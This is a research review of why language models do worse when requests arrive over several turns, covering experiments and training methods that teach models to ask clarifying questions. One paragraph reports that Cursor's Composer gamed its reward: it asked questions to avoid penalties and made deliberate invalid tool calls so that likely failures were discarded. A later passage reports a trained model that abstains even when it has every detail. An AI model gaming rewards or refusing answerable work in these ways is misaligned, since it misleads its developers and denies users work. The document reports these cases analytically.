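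The average for Concat is also 6.5 points below that for Full, so about 30% of the loss on Python functions came from the new wording or the list format. The other 15 points came from receiving the pieces one at a time.

o3 reasons at length before it answers, but it lost more than either of the other two models in the table. Laban and colleagues found that the two reasoning models in their test wrote replies about a third longer than the others did, and they suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions.

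### Good runs and bad runs

Since each model attempted each instruction ten times, Laban and colleagues could compare its good runs with its bad ones. They define two measures for each instruction and average them:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% between Full and Sharded. GPT-4.1's 90th percentile score fell from 82 to 71, while its 10th percentile score fell from 68 to 24. A model could succeed in one run and fail in the next when given the same details in the same kind of conversation.

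Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable rather than less able. But for tasks that a model either passes or fails, this partly follows from how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Whether a model writes a correct function in three runs out of ten or in seven, its aptitude for that function is 100 and its unreliability is also 100. A model that drops from ten successes to seven therefore shows no loss of aptitude, although it now fails 30% of the time.

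Random word choice explains only part of the variation. Researchers can lower a setting called temperature so that a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. In a smaller test, this cut GPT-4o's unreliability in the Full condition from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In Sharded, where a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user had the same setting.

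### Answering before the details arrive

The Recap condition gives the best evidence about why models do worse. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 in Full, 90.9 in Concat, 59.1 in Sharded and 76.6 in Recap. The last message in Recap contains the same pieces as the single message in Concat, plus a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong. If the earlier conversation did no harm, Recap should score about as well as Concat. It scored 14 points lower, so something in the earlier conversation was still misleading the model after it had every detail.

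Forgetting what the user said is probably not the main problem. In Snowball, every message repeats all the earlier pieces, but GPT-4o scored only 65.3, recovering 6 of the 34 points it had lost. GPT-4o-mini recovered more, rising from 50.4 to 61.8, but stayed far below its Concat score of 84.4.

Laban and colleagues instead blame premature commitment. The model fills in the missing details itself, writes a complete answer, and then bases its later answers on that one. A user who asks for a tokenizer might immediately get one that lowercases the text and removes stopwords. If they later say the output should contain every word exactly as it appears in the file, the model may delete the lowercasing step but leave in the line that removes stopwords.

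Program length fits this explanation. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in Sharded conversations and 668 in Full. The programs also tended to grow with each new attempt, as they would if the model kept patching old code instead of starting again.

The appendix also compares final scores by when a model first attempted a complete answer. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, the average score rose steadily from 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns to 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Every model scored higher when its first attempt came in the last fifth than in the first, and GPT-4o's score rose from 36.0 to 90.4.

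This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting. A correct answer ends the conversation, so a correct first attempt is always in the last turn. Unless Laban and colleagues measured progress against the number of turns the conversation could have had, even a quick success counts as a late attempt. Models may also wait longer on some kinds of problem than on others.

Another comparison in the appendix avoids the second difficulty because it uses runs of the same model on the same instruction. For Python functions, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3 on average and those with the longest scored 42.5. Short replies are more likely to be questions and less likely to contain a full program. But poor performance could also cause the longer replies, since a conversation that goes badly has more turns in which the programs can grow.

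Warning the model helps a little. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask. Its average score over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2, but its score on Python functions rose from 61.3 to 68.0, recovering about a quarter of what it had lost. Training may help more. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to wait for the details before answering, and these models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores on arithmetic problems.

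These comparisons don't completely separate the effect of late details from the effect of bad drafts. *SpecPath* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, notes that in tests of this kind the existing code often changes along with the conversation. In the Sharded condition, a model gets its details late and also sees its own faulty programs. The Recap results suggest that the faulty programs matter, but the earlier conversation also contains other text that could have an effect.

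### Two messages are enough

Real users rarely reveal one small fact at a time, so Laban and colleagues also varied the number of pieces. They cut each of 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell most with the first cut, from 81 when the whole instruction came in one message to 38 when it came in two. It was 19 when the instruction came in eight. They conclude that the number of pieces hardly matters once there are at least two, although a fall from 38 to 19 is considerable.

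All 31 instructions were unusually complex, with enough content for eight pieces, while most in the main experiment had three to five. A model given half of such an instruction still has to guess a lot. Splitting a short request into two messages may do less harm.

Extra messages don't always lower the score. In a translation task, the user supplied two more sentences of a German document in each message, and GPT-4o translated the document at least as well as when it got the whole text at once. A new sentence doesn't make the earlier translations wrong. Similarly, many of the requests in *FronTalk* added something new to the page, which may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike Claude 4 Sonnet, did better when the requests came over ten turns. But if a user reveals that a function's input is a dictionary rather than a list, the model may have to change every line.

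### A user who never objects

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that guessing is reasonable for a model, because its training rewards helpful answers and often penalizes evasive ones. They attribute the trouble to a misunderstanding between the user and the model. When a user responds to a wrong program with another detail, they are pointing out something the model missed, but the model may think they have accepted the program and are adding a request.

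They divide the task into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

chance of a response = sum over everything the user might want of (chance that the model infers this × chance that it then gives that response)

A model can be excellent at the second part and still fail because of the first. Liu and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve this, because it only makes them better at guessing what an average user wants.

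The simulated user does behave oddly. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a later study with the same kind of conversation, includes the instructions for its simulated user, which describe the user as "inherently lazy" and tell it not to be proactive. A real person who noticed that a program removed the stopwords would probably complain.

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues put another model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant works from. It follows a few rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the original instructions. The table gives percentage success rates on the Python functions.

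| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.2 | 51.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2 | 39.4 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 98.3 | 78.4 | 86.1 |

The mediator recovered about two-thirds of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and 39% for DeepSeek. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's average over four tasks from 53.6 to 56.5, whereas the mediator raised it to 73.9. Like the Snowball result, this suggests that forgetting is not the main problem.

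But these results fit premature commitment just as well. One of the mediator's rules is to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, so the assistant no longer sees its own earlier programs. Someone who thought those programs were the problem would also have removed them.

Missing information is also a problem only early in the conversation. By the end, the user has supplied every piece, and the Concat results show that models can usually work out what the user wants from those pieces. In Recap, the user even says that the earlier answers were wrong and repeats everything, yet GPT-4o scored well below its Concat score. Missing information can therefore explain only part of the loss.

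Liu and colleagues support their claim about larger models by saying that every model in the original experiment lost about 60% of its score. In the published results, however, the models kept roughly 60%. The share they kept also varied between models, particularly on Python functions, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84% and o3 kept 61%.

Newer models still lose performance, though by very different amounts. In the table above, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, lost more than half of its score on Python functions, while DeepSeek lost a fifth. Liu and colleagues fixed the order of the pieces instead of letting the simulated user choose, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated its test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Results improved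 most on Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

### A detail that arrives during the work

A coding agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work, which gives it more time to build on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of a detail changes over such a run. Their 84 tasks, each missing some information, came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that require software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real code.

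The agents in this experiment could not ask questions. The researchers instead inserted a message with the missing detail, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same agent needed with the complete instruction. For comparison, the agents also did each task with the complete instruction from the start, and with the detail missing throughout.

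Gulati and colleagues expected late details to be worth less, and express this as a bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of the information at time t. C(t) is the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing detail. Suppose knowing the file format from the start would raise the success rate by 40 points. If half of the agent's actions so far depended on the format, learning it now can add at most 20 points.

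The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. An agent cannot undo sending an email, but it can rewrite code in a file. Gulati and colleagues did not measure C(t), so their experiment tests whether a detail loses value over time, not whether the formula is right.

The researchers expected details about the goal, such as what to deliver, to lose value quickly because they affect almost everything the agent does. They expected details about the input, such as where the data is, to lose value more slowly because the agent can look for the data itself. The table shows the share of cases (one task with one model) in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

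| Missing detail | Cases | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
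| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, a goal detail given 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as one given at the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models chose JSON by default. When they learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV, they produced CSV from the beginning. When they learned at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

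These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first action, or after the second in the longest tasks. The samples are also small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference between 14 and 9 successes out of 18.

On SWE-Bench Pro, when a detail arrived 90% of the way through a run, the success rate was still higher than without it, by 12 points for constraints and inputs and 25 points for goals. This contradicts the abstract's claim that any kind of detail leaves the agent worse off if it arrives after the middle of a run than if it never arrives. On MCP-Atlas, late goal details made no real difference. Late input details lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.25 at 90%, a difference of about two cases. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a significant benefit only for goal and constraint details in tasks where the missing detail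 causes failure, and only up to 30% of the run.

Timing may matter less for code because the tests check only the final version, and an agent can rewrite its work until then. But the design also makes timing look less important on SWE-Bench Pro than it is. Some repairs took a single action when the agent had the complete instruction, so for those repairs all five messages arrived at the same moment. The inserted message may also be easier to notice than the same detail in a long instruction, which could be why some scores at 10% are higher than scores with complete instructions. With so few cases, this could equally be chance.

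A late answer also wastes work, even when the model still completes the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the message came at the 10% mark, the model had already taken 0.7 actions that had no counterpart in a run with complete instructions. At the 90% mark, it had taken 10.4. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so the true waste is probably lower.

The results for TheAgentCompany show little about timing. The agents succeeded on at most 29% of those tasks even with complete instructions, and goal details made no reliable difference no matter when they were given.

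### When agents ask

Gulati and colleagues used tasks from TheAgentCompany to see when agents choose to ask questions. They ran 100 sessions with each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call this natural behavior, even though the prompt warned the models that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. Without those instructions, the models might have asked even less.

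The researchers also describe GPT-5.2 as asking too often. But every task in these sessions had something missing, so a model that asks in half of them fails to ask in the other half. Some of the gaps were harmless, but the researchers selected tasks from all three of their groups, including those in which the gap causes failure.

The results also don't establish that the models asked too late. The evidence that goal details lose their value after 10% comes from MCP-Atlas, but the models were asking in TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal details had no clear effect. If the MCP-Atlas pattern holds more widely, a question about the goal at 43% or 50% comes after the answer has lost most of its value. On repairs like those in SWE-Bench Pro, the question would still be well worth asking.

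### Why extra turns can both help and hurt

In ColBench, extra turns more than doubled GPT-4o's success rate on Python functions. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, they lowered it by 27 points. The two results are compatible because they start from different single messages. ColBench compares a conversation with a message that leaves details out, while Laban and colleagues compare it with a message that contains everything. Together they suggest this order:

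guessing the missing details < learning them over several turns < having them all at the start

When the studies of bug reports and freelance jobs tested all three conditions, the results with details given during the work fell between the results without those details and the results with them from the start. The repairs in SWE-Bench Pro mostly followed the same order.

A model can do worse in a conversation than with a complete request because it never learns some of the details or because it learns them too late. In the Sharded condition, the user supplies every detail unless the model succeeds first, so the loss comes from timing. The coding agent in *Asking What Matters* and the models that write functions in ColBench get answers before they write code, so they have no earlier drafts to mislead them. The coding agent's remaining loss comes mainly from details that the questions failed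 to uncover.

The earlier example of a tokenizer with three missing details shows how the two effects combine. There the model succeeded 17% of the time by guessing and 80% of the time with a complete description. Suppose it learns all three details, but over several turns, and that this costs it the same proportion of its success as GPT-4o lost on Python functions:

0.8 × (61.3 ÷ 88.4) = 0.55

That is worse than a complete request, but more than three times as good as guessing. If the model's guess about each detail is right 90% of the time instead of 60%, it succeeds 58% of the time without any conversation (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), and a conversation with the same losses from bad timing does slightly worse. In both cases, the conversation is worth having if the model collects the answers before it writes anything, because bad timing then does little or no harm.

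In the Sharded condition, the user gives the next detail without commenting on the programs the model writes, so these losses are not evidence against showing the user a draft. Drafts helped in *Sketch2Code*, where the simulated user commented on every page. A draft is most likely to do harm when the user doesn't examine it, which is more likely with a function than with a web page.

If a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation. This turns the Sharded condition into something close to Concat, where GPT-4o wrote 82.9% of the Python functions correctly, compared with 61.3% in Sharded. The user should check the consolidated request before pasting it, because the model may have included its own assumptions among the user's requirements.

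## Training models to ask

Language models often answer before they know enough, and telling them to ask helps only a little. One explanation is that they learned this habit in training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies to the same message and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Wu and colleagues argue that this mostly rewards the next reply, whatever happens later in the conversation. Someone comparing a finished tokenizer with a question about capital letters may well prefer the tokenizer, because its wrong assumptions haven't caused trouble yet.

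A reward for immediate correctness also favors guessing over asking. GPT-4o's guesses on ColBench passed the tests 16% of the time, but a question can never pass because it contains no program.

If this explanation is right, a model should ask more, and produce better artifacts, when its reward depends on how the conversation turns out. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang (2024) tried this on ambiguous factual questions. The method simulates how the conversation continues after each reply and favors replies that lead to the right answers. This raised the accuracy score by 5% compared with judging replies only on what came before them. Such experiments test the explanation only indirectly, since a new reward can change a habit whatever caused it.

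### Scoring a reply by what follows

Wu and colleagues' training method, CollabLLM, applies the idea to code, documents and mathematics. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user continues the conversation several times, and the reply earns the average score of these conversations:

multiturn-aware reward = average score of the simulated conversations that follow the reply

score of a conversation = task score − length penalty + interactivity

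For code, the task score depends on whether the final program passes its tests. The length penalty is 0.0005 per token, up to 1. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues simulate three continuations of each reply and look no more than two turns ahead.

The paper applies several rewards to the two replies in the tokenizer example, the function based on guesses and the message that asks questions. The function scores higher with a model that judges helpfulness, because it looks more complete. A reward for immediate correctness gives both replies zero, since the function is wrong and the message contains no function. The multiturn-aware reward is much higher for the message, especially when it is computed over the next two or three turns, because by then the user has answered and the model has written a correct function.

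To see how the parts add up, take an example with invented figures. Suppose the guess leads to a correct function in one of three continuations, with conversations averaging 1,000 tokens and an interactivity rating of 0.3. Suppose the question leads to a correct function in two of three, with conversations averaging 600 tokens and a rating of 0.8.

guess: 0.33 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.13

question: 0.67 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.17

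Only about a third of the question's advantage comes from more correct functions. Nearly half comes from the interactivity rating, whose instructions give the top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". CollabLLM therefore rewards questions directly as well as through their results, so it tests the explanation less cleanly.

Wu (2026) reprints the full conversation in *Collaborative AI Agents*, and it also shows that the questions were only part of the reason for the success. The model asked which version of NLTK the user had, and the user didn't know. It didn't ask about capitals or stopwords but left them alone, which was what the user wanted. A model that guessed in one pass could have got those two details right by doing only what the user requested.

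### Small gains on code

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and tested it on BigCodeBench-Chat, a set of Python tasks that a simulated user describes vaguely at first. They generated conversations on 500 training problems, with GPT-4o as the assistant and GPT-4o-mini as the user. One version learned to imitate the replies with the highest rewards. Another learned from pairs of replies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. They then trained each version further on its own conversations, using a reinforcement learning method called PPO for the first and more DPO for the second.

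| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Pass rate (%) | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.3 | 1,590 | 22.0 |
| Told to ask | 11.0 | 1,510 | 33.7 |
| Imitation | 11.7 | 1,350 | 42.0 |
| DPO on generated conversations | 12.3 | 1,350 | 46.7 |
| DPO, then DPO on its own conversations | 13.0 | 1,310 | 52.0 |
| Imitation, then PPO on its own conversations | 14.0 | 1,350 | 40.7 |

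The best version's success rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than the untrained model's and 3 points higher than that of the model that had only been told to ask. Even if the test used all 600 problems that Wu and colleagues sampled, the standard error of each difference would be nearly two points, so the 3-point gain could be due to chance. The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is a relative gain averaged over three kinds of task. On code, it corresponds to a rise of two points, from 11.0 to 13.0.

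Interactivity rose much more than the pass rate, as expected, since the training rewards interactivity directly. The version with the highest pass rate was less interactive than both DPO versions, so asking more questions, or more engaging ones, did not reliably raise the pass rate.

Wu and colleagues tested how far ahead the reward should look when a model is trained to write documents. There is no such comparison for code. They compared three rewards for the immediate reply with multiturn-aware rewards that look one, two or three turns ahead. One of the immediate rewards has the same ingredients as CollabLLM's, including interactivity, so comparing it with the multiturn-aware rewards isolates the effect of looking ahead. Looking further ahead generally gave better documents and shorter conversations, and the team chose two turns as a compromise between benefit and cost. But the documents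 improved only slightly. All six versions scored within about a point of each other on the 100-point scale of BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a target text.

### Questions nobody needed

Training a model to ask can also make it ask when the request is clear. Wu and colleagues trained a model on code, then tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. One story describes a child's trip to the zoo with grandparents, followed by an evening at home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous because it could mean leaving the zoo or leaving the child. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and otherwise answer directly.

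After training, the model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%. It also asked needlessly on 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6%. It still became better at telling the two kinds apart, since the gap between these rates grew from 7 percentage points to 25.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If a needless question is as bad as a missing one, the trained model makes the right choice more often only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous:

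0.528p + 0.723(1 − p) > 0.163p + 0.904(1 − p), so p > 0.33

Here p is the share of ambiguous requests. The threshold would be lower if a wrong guess did more harm than an unnecessary question, as is likely for a long program.

A badly designed reward can also teach a model to ask for the wrong reason. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes training Composer, the model in the company's programming tool. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. It had earlier exploited a similar loophole by deliberately making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalizing them.

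### Which turn earned the score

A ColBench conversation can run for ten rounds, but the tests produce a score only at the end. A successful conversation may contain one useful question and four useless ones, and the score doesn't show which one was useful. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. CollabLLM deals with it by simulating what follows each reply. Zhou and colleagues developed SWEET-RL, which instead learns only from recorded conversations. For the programming tasks, they used 15,000 conversations between the simulated user and a Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained for the task.

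The method gives each reply an *advantage*, which is the change that reply makes to the expected final score. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of success at the start. It asks what form the data takes, and the answer raises the chance to 50%. It then asks something the user has already explained, and the chance stays at 50%. Finally, it writes a function that passes every test, so the score is 1.

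advantages: 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.8

final score − expected score at the start: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

A model trained to imitate this conversation will copy both the useful question and the useless one. If training also used the advantage of each question, the model could learn to ask only the useful one.

Nobody knows the true advantages, so Zhou and colleagues train a second model, the critic, to estimate them. They take two recorded conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a higher score. The critic scores every reply by the assistant and adds up the scores in each conversation. The Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons, turns the difference between the totals into a probability:

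chance that the first conversation is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (first total − second total)))

β is a fixed number that controls how much a given difference counts. Training adjusts the critic so that this probability is high when the first conversation really was the better one. Comparing totals works because the advantages in a conversation add up to its final score minus the expected score at the start, and that starting point is the same for both conversations. No one has to label individual replies. If questions about the form of the data keep appearing in the better conversations, their scores rise.

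The critic also sees the reference artifact, which the model under training never does. It can therefore tell that a question about the data's form matters because the finished function expects a list of dictionaries. In one example, the critic correctly favored a reply about whether a returned list could contain duplicates. Length and formatting tended to sway a general model that judged the same replies, even though it could also see the reference.

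For code, the critic starts as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. It calculates a reply's score from how likely it finds the reply's words:

score of a reply = average over its tokens of log(probability under the critic ÷ probability under the original model)

Zhou and colleagues then use the critic to train the assistant one turn at a time. At each point in a recorded conversation, the assistant writes 16 replies and the critic ranks them. The researchers pair a random reply from the top half, labeled as preferred, with a random reply from the bottom half, labeled as rejected, and train the assistant on these pairs with DPO. After training, the assistant does not need the critic or the reference artifact.

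### How much the hidden reference helped

The table compares SWEET-RL with two simpler methods. One trains the model to imitate successful conversations. The other, multi-turn DPO, compares whole conversations and makes all the replies in the better one more likely. The win rate is against GPT-4o's pages, as before.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Success on code (%) | Similarity of web pages | Win rate on web pages (%) |
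|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 72.4 | 33.8 |
| Imitation of successes | 28.2 | 75.2 | 38.6 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 | 76.9 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 77.7 | 48.2 |

SWEET-RL raised the success rate on code by 18 points, which brought the small model up to GPT-4o's level. The untrained model's prompt already told it to ask questions, so this gain is in addition to any benefit from the instruction. On web pages, SWEET-RL beat multi-turn DPO by 5.4 points in win rate but by only 0.8 points in similarity.

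Most of SWEET-RL's advantage depends on giving its critic the hidden reference, which shows what the user wants. Without the reference, success on code fell to 31.2%, lower than multi-turn DPO achieves with no critic. Judging each turn separately therefore helped only when the critic had the reference. This limits the method to tasks with a known target, although developers could create such tasks from existing programs.

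The method is also sensitive to how the critic calculates its scores. When Zhou and colleagues used the total over a reply's tokens instead of the average, the assistant's replies became shorter and shorter and its success rate fell to 3.6%. With a critic that produced a score directly instead of through word probabilities, the success rate was 36.2%. SWEET-RL also needs plenty of data, and did worse than multi-turn DPO with only 3,000 training samples.

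SWEET-RL also raised the score of the larger Llama 3.1 70B from 35.0% to 45.6%, although the recorded conversations came from the weaker 8B model. Training the 70B model to imitate those conversations instead lowered its score to 31.9%, probably because the 8B model was a worse collaborator.

### What the trained models do differently

Zhou and colleagues report that, on code, the trained model learned to gather information over several rounds before answering. In the conversation about recognizing tribes, it also summarized what it had learned before asking more. In its last message, it reasoned at length and corrected its own mistake, though it had not been specifically trained to do this.

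On web pages, the model learned to show a rough page first, use the comments to fix the main features, and leave small edits until the end. This order is sensible because there is little point in adjusting a button's colour before its position is settled.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate these habits with individual conversations rather than counts, so it is unclear how general they are. In the web design conversation, the simulated user said that the target page's text was centred, then right-aligned, then centred again. The model changed the alignment to match the second comment without pointing out the contradiction. It also said that it still hadn't added the diagonal grid from the original request, but instead of adding it, the model asked whether the user still wanted it. A model trained on such conversations may learn to follow the latest comment even when the user has made a mistake.

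### Rewarding a model for waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, take a different approach to early answers. They train models on requests that arrive in pieces, as in the experiments by Laban and colleagues. In 90% of the conversations, the user eventually supplies every piece, and the model earns a point if its final answer is correct. In the other 10%, the user never supplies some pieces, and the model earns a point only if its last message contains the word "Abstain".

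Training begins with complete requests, to measure how well the model can do, and then moves to requests split into two pieces. Each time the model's average reward reaches 80% of its starting level, the number of pieces goes up by one, to a maximum of five. The number increases gradually because long conversations would give an untrained model very few successes to learn from.

In one example, the question is how many vines someone needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. An untrained model assumes that he wants ten plants and answers immediately. The trained model lists what it would need to know, such as how many tomatoes each vine produces, and does not answer until the user supplies it. The reward does not require the model to ask a question, but a list of missing details gives the user much the same information.

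The table shows the results on code. "All at once" means that the model gets every piece in a single message.

| Model | All at once, before | All at once, after | In pieces, before | In pieces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.4 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.7 | 31.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 44.8 |

Qwen3-8B gained almost 10 points when the details came in pieces, but still scored 18 points lower than when it got them all at once. It recognized when a programming request was missing details 72% of the time, up from 29%. Training it to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, did not improve its programs.

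Li and colleagues also varied the share of conversations with missing pieces. The table gives averages for Qwen3-1.7B over four kinds of task. The "score kept" is the model's score when requests arrive in pieces divided by its score when they arrive all at once.

| Share of training conversations with missing pieces | Score kept (%) | Correct abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
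| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

The model in the 0% row was rewarded only for its answer at the end of the conversation, yet it abstained less often than before training. Moving the reward from the next reply to the end was therefore not enough to make it admit that it lacked information. A likely reason is that the user in this training supplies the details whether or not the model asks, so asking doesn't raise the model's reward, and an early guess lowers it only if the guess misleads the model later. Rewards for the final result probably encourage questions only when the model must ask to get the details, as in ColBench.

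At 50%, the model apparently learned that abstaining was an easy way to earn points, and it abstained even when it had every detail. As with Composer, the reward has to penalize unnecessary caution.

### Better questions or better code

A model may score higher after training because it asks better questions, because it has become a better programmer, or because it has learned what the users in one benchmark usually want. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the model before and after training in the other two conditions. If the trained model did better with a complete description, it would have become better at programming. If it did better in a single pass with details missing, part of the gain would come from better guesses. Neither CollabLLM nor SWEET-RL includes these tests.

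Training may improve results for reasons other than better questions. CollabLLM first trains Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which the assistant was GPT-4o, a much better programmer, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's code rather than its questions. In ColBench, Llama 3.1 70B wrote both the training tasks and the test tasks. A model trained on thousands of these tasks could learn that the functions often take a list of dictionaries, and guess correctly without asking. Zhou and colleagues suspect that imitation often taught the model to memorize solutions to the training tasks.

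The results from Li and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Qwen3-8B's score with all the details rose from 60.0 to 63.2, so it did become slightly better at writing code. If it had kept the same share of that score as before, its score for requests in pieces would have risen only from 35.0 to 36.9:

63.2 × (35.0 ÷ 60.0) = 36.9

It actually reached 44.8, so about 8 of the 10 points came from handling the conversation better. The user supplied the details anyway, so these points reflect better timing and use of details rather than better questions.

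CLARITI still provides the clearest evidence that training can improve a model's questions, because the answers to its questions went to a coding agent that had not been trained with it. For SWEET-RL, the transcripts and the size of the gain suggest that questions contributed to the improvement, but they don't show how much.

### Adapting to the simulated user

A trained model may also have adapted to one simulated user. Zhou and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each used one model to simulate the user in both training and testing. The trained model could learn which wording gets a full answer from that simulated user without becoming better at questioning anyone else. In her dissertation, Wu warns that simulated users are often too cooperative. They accept vague answers, forget their own requirements, or supply information that a real user would not have. If the simulated user corrects every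 wrong assumption, the model is less likely to learn to check its assumptions.

The quality of the simulated user affects how much a model learns to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a question according to how much the reply helps another model find the right answer. When GPT-4o simulated the user, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests in a question-answering test. The rate was 86% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the user, but only 46% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smallest model's replies probably did not match what the user was supposed to want, so good questions went unrewarded. Beyond a certain level, a stronger simulated user made little difference.

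Other researchers vary the user's behaviour instead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a method that automatically rewrites precise requests as vague ones and rewards the model for respecting the user's preferences. According to the survey, the resulting model asks clarifying questions only when necessary, which would avoid the drawback seen with CollabLLM.

*MIMESIS* (2026) also trains the simulated user. It argues that ordinary language models make poor substitutes for people because they change the difficulty of tasks, so an agent's success rate with them can differ greatly from its success rate with people. Its simulated users have 4 or 9 billion parameters and learn 13 kinds of behaviour found in records of real users' conversations and thoughts. On average across eight environments, agents trained with these models did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5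 as the user, whichever of nine other models played the user in the tests. A simulated user's realism thus seems to matter more than its general ability, at least once it is competent. But the nine test users were also language models, so the comparison shows only that the agents' skills transferred to unfamiliar simulated users. It doesn't show whether they would transfer to people.

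## Real people and deployed assistants

In most of the experiments described so far, a language model played the user, though people answered the questions in the test of ClarifyGPT. Other studies with people rarely compare a single pass with a conversation. Most compare different ways of conversing, and they often record what people thought of the result instead of testing it.

### Crowd workers writing documents

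Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with 201 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each worker wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They first answered a few short questions about their topic to form a rough idea, then worked with an assistant for at least eight turns. The assistant was the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with an instruction to ask questions, or CollabLLM. The workers didn't know which one they had.

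CollabLLM's headline result is a 17.6% rise in user satisfaction over ordinary Llama. This figure matches the difference in a single rating, in which 56.9% of CollabLLM's users gave their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of Llama's users. The gain is therefore in percentage points, and it concerns the document rather than the conversation. The shares who gave their document at least an 8 were much closer, at 91.4% and 88.5%. The percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap of 17.6 points about one time in twenty.

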